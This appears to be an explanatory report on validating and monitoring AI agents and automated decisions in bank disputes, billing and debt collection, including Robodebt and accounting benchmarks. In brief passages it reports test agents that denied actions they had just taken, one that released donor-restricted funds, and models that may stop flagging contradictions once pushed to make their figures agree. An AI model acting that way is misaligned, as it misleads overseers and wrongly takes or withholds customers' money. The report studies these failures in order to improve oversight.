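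The validators need expertise, independence and enough standing to get the agent changed. US regulators call this combination "effective challenge" in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued jointly in April 2026. Standing is probably the hardest to secure. The Apple Card launched, for example, even though Goldman Sachs's board had heard four days earlier that the disputes system wasn't fully ready.

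Validators can read a scorecard to see how many points an applicant loses for a missed payment and judge whether that is sensible, but they can't read a language model this way. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms thought that traditional validation would become unsustainable as agents became more common. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, but they are right that a bank can't find out whether a model handles disputes well by inspecting its inner workings.

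Huyut argues that a bank should validate the model together with its harness, the software around it. If the bank later gives the agent a new search tool, the earlier validation results may no longer apply. In Huyut's experiment, agents that had to search for the rules broke them in 17.1% of conversations when the search found no relevant section and in 10.3% when it found one.

If a vendor supplies the system, the validators may not get its code or data. US regulators still expect a bank to understand a vendor's statistical model and check its results. A bank should want at least that much understanding and checking for an agent. It also needs to know when the vendor changes the underlying language model, because its earlier tests were run on the old one.

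Past cases make convenient tests because each one already has a resolution, but the resolution may be wrong. If staff got 50 of 1,000 old disputes wrong, an agent that copies the staff's decisions exactly scores 100%, while an agent that gets every case right scores 95%. Investigators therefore have to work out the right answers again. If the agent asks a question that nobody asked at the time, the old file also won't contain an answer.

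The tests may also be too easy. In Huyut's first pilot, the bank's manual had only 11 sections and customers said how many days had passed since they signed a loan. The models handled 97.3% to 100% of cases correctly in every set-up. Huyut then lengthened the manual, replaced day counts with calendar dates, combined requests and added a second customer message, and the averages fell to around 90%. A bank that had stopped after the first pilot could have launched an agent that couldn't reliably count 14 days. It could also have missed that adding 80 harmless entries to the customer's record raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%, so the test cases should include customers with long histories.

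During shadow running, the agent works on live disputes but its resolutions have no effect, and staff resolve the same cases without seeing its answers. Suppose there are 2,000 disputes and the agent disagrees with the staff on 140. Investigators find that the agent was right in 80 of these and the staff in 60. Both could still be wrong in some of the other 1,860, so the investigators reopen 200 of those and find six errors, which suggests about 56 across the 1,860. The agent's error rate is then about 5.8% and the staff's about 6.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shadow running also doesn't test how the agent deals with people, because it can't question customers or write to merchants.

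The bank could next give the agent a random 5% of disputes under $100, with a person approving every refusal. Random selection matters because an agent that gets only the simple cases will look better than the staff who get the rest. Even then, investigators would need to check about 3,800 of the agent's cases and 3,800 of the staff's to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% and a 3% error rate.

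Banks don't always finish these checks before using a system. In their guidance on statistical models, US regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. A surge in claims like Bank of America's would be such a need, but a surge is also when an untested system can do the most harm.

Finally, somebody needs the authority and the means to stop the agent. According to Certavixx, the Financial Stability Board's list of controls for agents includes a "kill switch". Handling disputes after a shutdown is harder than stopping the agent. If the agent resolves 5,000 disputes a day and the remaining staff can resolve 500, the backlog grows by 4,500 a day while the legal deadlines keep running. The bank might leave a faulty agent on because it can't manage without it. To prepare, it can keep enough trained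 staff or plan to pay provisional credit automatically during a shutdown, and it should rehearse the plan.

### Which systems does the guidance cover?

The April 2026 guidance covers neither AI agents nor most fixed rules, although American banks would naturally look there for these checks. It replaced guidance from 2011 and defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This definition leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

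The guidance therefore covers a credit score but not Bank of America's filter or the hypothetical dispute agent. This is awkward for a dispute process that combines a rule, a score and an agent, because the guidance applies only to the score.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving agents out of the guidance. Validation methods for scorecards work poorly on agents, and hastily written rules might have forced banks to do pointless work. Also, under the footnote, banks should use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, but this helps least at banks with weak governance.

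The guidance is also mild where it does apply. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or use unsafe practices. Regulation E, for example, still requires a reasonable investigation whatever software the bank uses.

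The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the OCC as saying that banks may consider expanding their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC also warned that the industry was still working out how to validate such systems.

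The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners. The agency follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", a term that also covers ordinary AI systems. The framework has 16 components, including permitted uses, human oversight, testing, monitoring and internal audit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might write down before launch: what the agent is and isn't for, which data it may see, what it may do, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Under the framework, a human on the loop must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, so a supervisor who sees only last week's totals would not qualify.

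Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework will probably still matter, because banks tend to prepare for the questions examiners ask. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group also published questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many that are too small for the April guidance.

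British supervisors have taken almost the opposite approach. Their main document, Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), has been in force since May 2024 and doesn't exclude agents, though it wasn't written with them in mind. Huyut notes that it covers AI only to the extent that banks use AI in models generally. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live expectation with "enforcement bite", so British banks have a stronger reason to follow it than American banks have to follow the April guidance. As published in 2023, SS1/23 also asks banks to consider applying the relevant checks to rule-based methods that aren't models, if these are complex and have a material effect on decisions, so a filter with three conditions might be too simple to qualify.

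Applying SS1/23 to agents isn't straightforward. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing how it applies to generative models, the prompts that instruct them and the software that fetches documents for them. If a bank adds "avoid unnecessary refunds" to its agent's instructions, the model stays the same but thousands of resolutions could change, so the bank should test the agent again.

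Hong Kong's approach is more specific to agents. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks there, issued a discussion paper on governing AI agents in 2026. According to *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by the researcher Kerry Thornhill published by Contestability, the paper proposes telling customers about the agent, offering them human help and review, keeping meaningful human oversight, and making the agent's actions traceable. The proposals are preliminary and create no new obligations. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry has welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, although smaller banks could find model governance difficult. For example, a bank with two validators would struggle to repeat every test whenever a vendor updates its model.

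In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed a single set of guidelines for all kinds of AI, explicitly including generative AI and agents. A financial institution would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it, and match its controls to the rating. This seems a better fit for a dispute process that combines a score with an agent, since the bank could rate the whole process. Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services*, reported in October that both centres were advancing their regulatory frameworks.

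### How many cases does the bank need to check?

With any of these approaches, the bank still has to estimate how often its live agent is wrong. The most direct way is to reopen a random sample of cases and investigate them from scratch.

If investigators check 3,000 resolutions and find no errors, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.999 raised to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

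For a bank that resolves two million cases a year, an error rate of 0.1% still means 2,000 errors.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | The error rate could be as high as | Possible errors in two million cases | Time needed at 20 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 | 10,000 hours |

One error among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, or roughly 3,200 errors a year. The calculation also assumes that the investigators notice every error. If they catch only half, finding none in 3,000 is compatible with up to 4,000 errors a year.

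The sample may also include too few of the customers who matter most. If 200,000 of the two million resolutions are refusals, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 300 of them. Even if all 300 are right, up to 1% of refusals, or 2,000, could still be wrong. If 10,000 of the cases involve a frozen account, the sample will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were resolved correctly, the error rate for frozen-account cases could be as high as 18%.

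The bank should therefore sample refusals separately. If it checked 3,000 of them and found no errors, it could conclude that it probably makes no more than about 200 wrong denials a year. It could take a smaller sample of approvals, mainly to look for fraud and overpayment.

Checking only the cases where customers complained is cheaper but misleading. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 refusals are wrong, and that one in ten wrongly refused customers complains, compared with one in a hundred of those refused correctly. The bank receives 2,360 complaints, of which 400 are justified. The error rate among complaints is therefore 17%, although only 2% of all refusals are wrong. Correcting every justified complaint would still leave 3,600 wrong refusals. Customers who don't complain may also have different problems, for example because they don't speak the bank's language well or don't realise that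 the chatbot misunderstood them.

Sampling resolved disputes misses any that were never opened. If the agent files "what is this $100?" as a routine question, the bank has no dispute to sample. Even a perfect random check of Goldman's closed cases would have missed the disputes that Apple never sent it. A bank also needs to sample conversations that ended without a dispute, and have someone check whether the customer was trying to report one.

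Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. Wells Fargo recorded about 190 living borrowers as dead. If there were 190 such errors among two million cases, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 25% chance of including any of them. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. To find the rare events, a bank does better to search its records for contradictions, such as repeated phone calls from a customer recorded as dead.

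Finally, a sample is evidence only about the system that produced it. If the vendor changes the model in July, the 3,000 clean cases from the spring show only how the agent performed before the change.

### What should the bank watch every day?

Reopening cases is slow, so between samples the bank relies on figures that it can collect automatically.

Reversals on appeal are useful because each one is a confirmed mistake, but the reversal rate can mislead. Suppose 400 refused customers appeal in a month and half of them win. The bank then adds an appeal button to its app, and the next month 2,000 people appeal and 600 win. The reversal rate has fallen from 50% to 30% even though the agent hasn't changed. More people appealed, so the bank found 400 more wrong denials than the month before.

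A customer whose appeal fails may still have had a case. Contestability describes a hypothetical lender that ignores income from any contract that can be ended with less than 90 days' notice. The agent applies this rule correctly to a woman whose contract has a 30-day notice period, and a human reviewer confirms the calculation. She objects to the rule itself, but her appeal would count as a correct refusal in the lender's statistics. A test that compares the agent with the bank's policy also can't show that the policy is bad.

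A low override rate can result from an excellent agent or from reviewers who approve everything without reading it. Planted test cases can help tell the two apart. Comparing reviewers also helps, as long as they receive similar cases. If one person overrides 12% of resolutions and the others about 3%, that person may be careless or may be the only one who phones the customers.

Banks commonly check for unfair treatment by comparing refusal rates between groups of customers, but the rates can match even when one group is treated unfairly. For example, the agent might refuse 100 of 1,000 claims from customers under 65 and 100 of 1,000 from older customers, with every refusal in the younger group right and half of those in the older group wrong. Rates can also differ when treatment is fair, because one group may send in more unfounded claims. The bank therefore has to investigate a sample of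 cases from each group, and it needs to sample small groups more heavily. A random sample of 3,000 cases contains about 60 from a group that makes up 2% of customers. Even if all 60 decisions are right, the error rate for that group could be almost 5%.

Complaint numbers fall when customers are happier, but also when a chatbot starts recording complaints such as "I never got my $100 back" as questions. They can rise because the bank has made complaining easier. Reading complaints is more useful than counting them, since customers often notice faults that nobody at the bank thought to test for.

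The action log is the best record of what the agent did. Some of Huyut's agents denied actions they had just taken, so the bank should compare the log with the agent's messages to customers, and software can do much of this. But an entry showing that the agent opened a sales receipt doesn't show that it read the amount correctly, and the log has no entry for a check the agent didn't make.

The bank could also store the agent's written reasoning. One member of the Bank of England's consortium thought that tracking a language model's reasoning could help people assess how decisions had evolved. The text may give investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove why the agent refused a claim.

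Each measure needs a level that triggers action and a named person who must act. Suppose investigators check 200 refusals a week and normally find four errors. If the alarm goes off at eight errors, chance alone will trigger it about one week in 20. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the alarm has just over a 50% chance of going off each week, so the bank will usually notice within a fortnight. At 200,000 refusals a year, the bank will wrongly refuse about 77 more customers than usual in each of those weeks. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and repeated false alarms may make staff slower to respond to a real one.

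### What have banks and supervisors shown so far?

Supervisors have published much more about what banks should do than about how well the checks work. The FCA's AI Live Testing is among the most promising sources of evidence, because firms that are ready to use an AI system can try it in real conditions with the regulator's support. The FCA confirmed the scheme in September 2025. Braidwood (2026), in *UK financial services AI*, a guide on a vendor's website, says the FCA selected eight firms for the second group in April 2026.

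A firm that takes part deserves credit for letting the regulator look closely, but taking part doesn't show that its system works. The examples the FCA published in October can help other firms design their tests. Customers would benefit more from knowing how many claims each system resolved and how many of its refusals were wrong, but public figures on this are hard to find.

Firms seem content with the existing testing schemes. Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the UK finance minister that most participants in the Bank's roundtables saw no case for another scheme at the Bank, because the FCA's schemes were sufficient. This is evidence of what firms want, but it is little help in judging whether the tests catch errors.

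The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two sessions with 21 firms in October 2025 on applying SS1/23 to AI. Such meetings can improve firms' practice, but they aren't inspections.

A first group of Hong Kong banks tested generative AI during 2025. That October, Chu (2025), an HKMA official, sent banks a circular recommending a report on the lessons, which covered preparing data, adjusting models, evaluating their output and monitoring them afterwards. In a newer scheme, 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses of AI agents, including fraud prevention and customer experience, according to *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026). These tests are only planned, so there is no evidence from them yet on how often an agent treats a customer wrongly.

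Banks' own announcements need at least as much caution. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that AI adoption has no clear definition and that there is no good way to measure the return on it. A bank that can't say what counts as an agent will struggle to list its agents in an inventory.

Supervisors may know more about banks' use of AI than they publish. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) reported in June that American regulators were privately questioning banks about their use of AI, but were not yet being prescriptive. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. Confidentiality probably makes banks more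 candid, but it also prevents customers and researchers from judging the answers.

Some of the most detailed public evidence on how well banks' own checks work still comes from enforcement after those checks failed. Wells Fargo, for example, took years to notice that its correction to the mortgage software had failed. If it had reopened a random sample of refused applications soon after the correction, it might have found the error years earlier, while some of the applicants still had their homes.

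## How are AI decisions checked in billing and accounts receivable?

Companies had ways to catch billing errors long before they had AI. *Accounts receivable* is the money that customers owe a firm, and the firm's record of it determines who gets a reminder, who loses service and who hears from a debt collector. A firm with a wrong billing record demands money that the customer has already paid or never owed, whereas a bank that wrongly denies a claim keeps money that the customer wants back. Customers are more likely to notice a demand than a quiet refusal, but they may then have to persuade staff who trust the record more than the caller.

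### From the order to the reminder

Billing starts with a record of what the customer bought, such as a meter reading, a phone contract or a purchase order. Software has turned these records into bills for decades, mostly by fixed rules, and it does this well as long as the record and the price are right.

When a payment arrives, the firm has to match it to an invoice. This is easy if the customer pays the exact amount and quotes the invoice number, but business customers often do neither. A shop might send $9,460 to cover three invoices totalling $10,000 and explain the difference in an email. A fixed rule can't do much with the email, but a language model can read it, find the three invoices and suggest how to divide the payment between them.

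The missing $540 is a *deduction*, an amount a buyer holds back because it thinks the invoice is too high. The shop says 12 chairs, at $45 each, arrived broken. If the seller agrees, it issues a *credit note*, a document that reduces what the buyer owes. If the delivery receipt shows 200 undamaged chairs, the seller may ask for the rest of the money. An AI agent can collect the order, the receipt and the shop's photographs, then draft either reply.

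Firms also automate reminders and use scores to choose which customers to chase first. These scores can prioritise the wrong customers, because a model trained on who paid after a reminder will pick out people who pay when pressed, and some of them may have paid a bill they didn't owe.

### How a paid bill can become a debt

Suppose a phone company bills a dental clinic £240 for March. The clinic pays on time but leaves out the invoice number. The company's software finds another customer with a similar name who also owes £240, and it credits the payment to that customer. The clinic's bill now looks overdue, so the rest of the system, working as designed, processes it as overdue.

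| Step | What happens | Control that could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | The clinic gets a correct bill | Matching the invoice to the order and delivery, which finds nothing wrong here |
| Payment | The software credits the wrong customer | A person approves any match that lacks an invoice number |
| Month-end | Two customers' balances are wrong | Staff reconcile individual accounts as well as totals |
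| Reminders | The clinic says it has paid | The company stops all collection until it has investigated |
| Service cut | The company is about to disconnect the clinic's phones | Someone who didn't record the payment checks the bank records first |
| Debt referral | The company is about to send the file to a collector | The software blocks the transfer of any account with an open dispute |

Matching the invoice to the order and the delivery prevents a different error, billing for something the company never supplied. The check is worth doing, but the clinic's bill was right.

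An approval limit requires a person to authorise any action above it. For matching payments, the limit should depend on how uncertain the match is, because a £240 payment can be mismatched as easily as a large one, and a £1,000 limit would not catch the error. A limit based on the amount makes more sense for credit notes, where a larger sum usually means a larger loss.

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records that should agree. If the company compares the money in its bank account with the total payments in its ledger, the figures will match because both include the £240. The error shows only in the individual accounts. When the other customer pays their own bill, their account will be £240 in credit, and staff who look into unexpected credits could trace the money back to the clinic. But if the other customer hasn't paid, they will stop getting reminders and have little reason to mention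 it.

A company that handles 100,000 payments a month and matches 99.5% of them correctly still makes 500 mistakes. Each mistake affects two customers, so 1,000 accounts are wrong.

*Separation of duties* means that no one person controls every step of a transaction. Firms adopted it mainly to prevent theft. An employee who can both record payments and issue credit notes could pocket a customer's £240 payment and hide the theft with a £240 credit. An AI agent with both powers could cause the same loss without dishonesty if it credited the customer to clear a balance that looked wrong instead of finding the misplaced payment.

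Splitting the two jobs between two agents doesn't necessarily make their decisions independent. If the agent that decides on disconnection relies on the ledger the other agent filled in, it will find an unpaid bill and also conclude that the clinic is overdue. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as the bank's record of who sent each payment.

The hold on collection is probably the most valuable of these controls because it works even when nobody yet knows what went wrong. But it depends on the company recognising a dispute, and a chatbot could misfile "we paid this on the 3rd" as a routine question. The company also has to tell everyone involved about the hold, including any debt collector, who may otherwise keep pursuing the customer after the company's own letters stop.

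### Robodebt

The best-known failure of automated debt-raising happened in government. Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, and it worked by arithmetic, without machine learning or a language model. (The sums here are in Australian dollars.)

The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, lists several later versions, including the Online Compliance Intervention, which required recipients to check and correct the agency's figures on a website. The agency compared the income people reported while on benefits with the income in their tax records. When it could not explain a difference, it used *income averaging*, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over the period they cover.

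But Australia calculates these benefits by the fortnight. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half with no income and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and reported none of it. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the student appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of $5,850, although the student owes nothing.

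Someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same tax record and would owe the $5,850, so averaging can't distinguish the two cases. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that the method assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. It worked especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

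Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for records. The online version removed most of that work. The software found the mismatch and sent a letter, and if the recipient didn't respond, it could calculate a debt from the average without staff reviewing the case. This let the department send far more letters than its investigators could have handled.

Recipients had to do the work that staff no longer did. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people had to disprove a debt by finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the legal power to demand these documents itself. The letters did not explain why or how the debt had arisen, and for some periods they had no phone number. In passages of its report reproduced by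 Self-Employed Australia, the inquiry criticises the department for asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, when nobody had warned recipients at the time that they would need to prove them.

A phone company that did this would bill customers for calls it couldn't show anyone had made, and ask them to prove they hadn't made the calls.

The scheme was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking supervisor. In 2018 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, again questioned whether averaging was legal, and officials put off dealing with the concerns. The government did not announce until November 2019, during a court challenge, that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages.

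### What Robodebt cost

Published figures for the scheme vary because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Amount | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts raised | $1.73 billion | More than 400,000 | Mortgage Business |
| Money wrongly recovered | More than $750 million | 381,000 | The New Daily |
| Compensation approved in June 2026 | $475 million | About 125,000 | SBS News |
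| Total cost to the government | More than $2.4 billion | No count given | SBS News |

The first figure, from Mortgage Business, is the amount the government demanded, and the second, from The New Daily (2023), is the amount it collected. If the two counts of people describe roughly the same group, most of those who got a demand paid at least some of it. A collections team that measures its software by the amount collected would therefore have considered Robodebt a moderate success, even though payment was no evidence that people owed the money.

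The government refunded the money and cancelled debts, and a first settlement added $112 million. Claimants later returned to court with evidence that the inquiry had uncovered. The new compensation averages $3,800 per claimant, based on figures in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The $2.4 billion probably includes refunds and cancelled debts, so it shouldn't be read as the government's net loss. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests, so that they wouldn't reduce claimants' benefits.

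Money doesn't cover all of it. SBS News reports that some of the people affected went without food, and that some died by suicide.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

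One of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) is that the agency pause recovery of a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. The report also recommends that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting recovery, and that recipients have a proper chance to challenge a debt before it goes to collectors.

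The Commission wanted automated decisions in general to have a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the automation works, and underlying rules that independent experts can access. Had outside experts been able to read Robodebt's rule early on, they could have found the fault by checking one student's payslips by hand, without a large sample of cases. The Commission also proposed a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

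Some of the less quoted recommendations address warnings that never reached the right people. The Commission wanted managers to consult frontline staff when designing a programme and to respond to the problems they report. It also wanted the agency to identify tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and show them to senior officials. If an agency repays each person who wins an appeal but doesn't change the rule, it will repeat the mistake with other people.

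The name Robodebt still has political force. In November 2026, the Australian Taxation Office faced comparisons with Robodebt over letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the treasurer confirmed a pause on these "nudge" letters, while the tax office pointed to the $2.2 billion it had collected in unpaid contributions. After Robodebt, the amount collected isn't a good answer to the comparison, though the comparison may well be unfair, since the employers could really owe the money.

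### How well does AI keep the books?

Collections teams rely on the firm's books, so AI errors in recording transactions can lead to mistaken payment demands. Most research covers bookkeeping as a whole rather than receivables specifically.

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), the main field study, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms using AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Heavy users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry, according to passages quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post on the study.

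The evidence on quality is weaker. Firms using AI spread transactions over 12% more categories, for example by separating bonuses from ordinary pay. This detail makes accounts more useful if the entries are correct, but the number of categories doesn't show whether they are. Choi and Xie also didn't assign AI at random in this part of the study, so better-run firms may have adopted it first. In a small pilot experiment with random assignment, people with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

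Experienced accountants tended to intervene when the software reported low confidence, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it carried a warning, according to Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, Stanford's account of the research. A firm that gives the checking to its newest employees because it looks simple may get little benefit from it. If software now does the routine work on which juniors used to learn, the firm also has to find another way to train experienced checkers.

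AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose, shows why the timing of checks matters. AI models kept a year of books for a real software company, and Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they drifted more than 15% away, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). The models sometimes recorded a transaction before they had identified it correctly, then based later entries on the mistake. A one-month trial would not have revealed the later drift. Reconciling the books every month, before the next month's entries go in, should limit how far errors carry forward.

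The models in that test are now old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine newer ones on 160 tasks written by accounting experts, such as posting invoices and reconciling accounts at invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria, but no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts.

These scores are lower than they would be on everyday bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that three earlier models had done badly on. They also left out tasks that required the model to ask a person a question, although a good accountant would often ask.

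Of 74 poor results from the top three models, none came from trouble using the software. The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular use.

In another task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check a law firm's record of costs that it had paid on behalf of clients. The ledger and the detailed record both showed zero, so the model reported that they reconciled. Both were wrong, because the firm had booked $23,500 of these costs in the wrong place. People make this mistake too, and a check of totals misses the clinic's £240 for the same reason.

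*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined where the errors arise. Six models were given bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for journal entries (records of each transaction), a balance sheet and a warning if the documents contradicted each other. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Several models were better at producing the entries than at adding them up. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right in 6.7% of cases, but when ordinary software added up its entries, the result was right in 47.3%. Firms can cheaply avoid these addition errors by using ordinary software for the sums.

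The link between an entry and its evidence is harder to fix. In a smaller set of tests with one model, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and firmer instructions to cite properly barely helped. This could matter a great deal for a disputed invoice, since a reviewer who opens the cited delivery receipt may be looking at another customer's.

Tumpati and colleagues also showed models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictory documents. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a model just prompted to make its figures agree may be less likely to report that they can't. An accounts receivable team should therefore test whether its automatic checks make an agent fail to report disputes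 that a person should handle.

### When fixed rules do better

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026), a November 2026 study of simulated Brazilian tax filings, suggests that replacing fixed rules with more flexible AI would not solve the problems seen in Robodebt. Theodoro and Theodoro planted errors in the companies' invoices, ledgers and scanned documents. They charged each system the expected fine for each error it missed and 250 reais for each false alarm.

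With clean scans, a strong set of fixed rules cost an average of 108 reais per company, compared with 5,699 for the best AI agent. The gap was much smaller with poor scans, at 4,937 for the rules and 5,986 for the best agent, because the rules could no longer read the documents properly.

In a later round of 60 companies, adding an AI agent's findings to those of the rules caught 9 more real errors but also raised 123 false alarms. The combination cost slightly less on average than the rules alone, though the difference could be due to chance, and it cost more for most of the companies. Having the same AI model only transcribe the scanned pages, with the rules doing the checking, cost less than the combination for 54 companies and more for none.

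Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, partly because one of their quality checks failed. Their rules also had an advantage over a real firm's rules, because the same people wrote the rules and chose which kinds of error to plant. When they changed the date format on delivery stamps, the rules missed all 15 late deliveries whose detection depended on those dates, while the agent found all 15. They had not written the rules to handle the new format, much as Robodebt's designers seem to have planned only for people with steady jobs.

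The division of labour still makes sense for matching payments. A language model can read the clinic's untidy email and extract the date and amount, and a rule can then block the credit to any account whose details don't match.

### What energy and phone companies must do

Regulators rarely require energy and phone companies to have a person approve each bill before sending it. They mostly limit what the company may do if the bill is wrong or the customer doesn't pay.

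In May 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks energy companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills, but does not specify how many bills a supplier should check. It adds to the existing rules without replacing them, so a supplier remains responsible for a wrong bill whatever software produced it.

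Under one of Ofgem's older, more concrete rules, a supplier generally can't charge a household for energy used more than 12 months earlier if it failed to bill for it at the time. This protects customers from the worst effects of meter errors that go unnoticed for years and gives suppliers a financial reason to look for them.

Ofgem also tightened its rules on prepayment meters in 2023, after reporters found debt agents forcing their way into vulnerable customers' homes to fit the meters. A household with a prepayment meter loses its supply when the credit runs out. Before fitting one without the customer's agreement, a supplier must try to contact the customer at least ten times and carry out a welfare visit. Software can send ten messages to a phone number that no longer works. The visit is a better safeguard because a person at the door may see an oxygen machine that isn't in any record.

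Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, requires large providers to have an independent body approve the accuracy of their billing systems. Providers must also respond proportionately when a customer doesn't pay, and give proper warning before cutting them off. Most banks' dispute systems get less outside checking than this. However, approval of a billing system would not necessarily cover a chatbot giving the wrong answer about a correct bill. In CXBench's utilities and telecoms tasks, AI agents reached the right outcome by the required process only about a quarter of the time.

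### Limits on automated collection

In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act lets consumers pause collection when an unpaid bill goes to an outside collector. If a consumer disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of getting the collector's notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has obtained verification of the debt and sent it to the consumer.

This protection is limited because some American courts have accepted verification that does little more than confirm what the original company says it is owed. A phone company that has credited a payment to the wrong account would confirm in good faith that the bill is unpaid. The collector could then resume collection without anyone having looked for the missing payment, even though everyone had followed the procedure. Proper verification would mean checking the customer's proof of payment against the bank records.

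The Act generally covers outside collectors, not companies collecting their own bills. It also covers only consumer debts, so the dental clinic couldn't have used it for a business phone line.

Under American rules, a collector is also presumed to be breaking the law if it phones more than seven times in seven days about one debt. This limit keeps automated calling from turning into harassment. The rules set no numerical limit on emails and texts, but collectors must offer a way to opt out of them. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, so many such calls need the person's prior consent.

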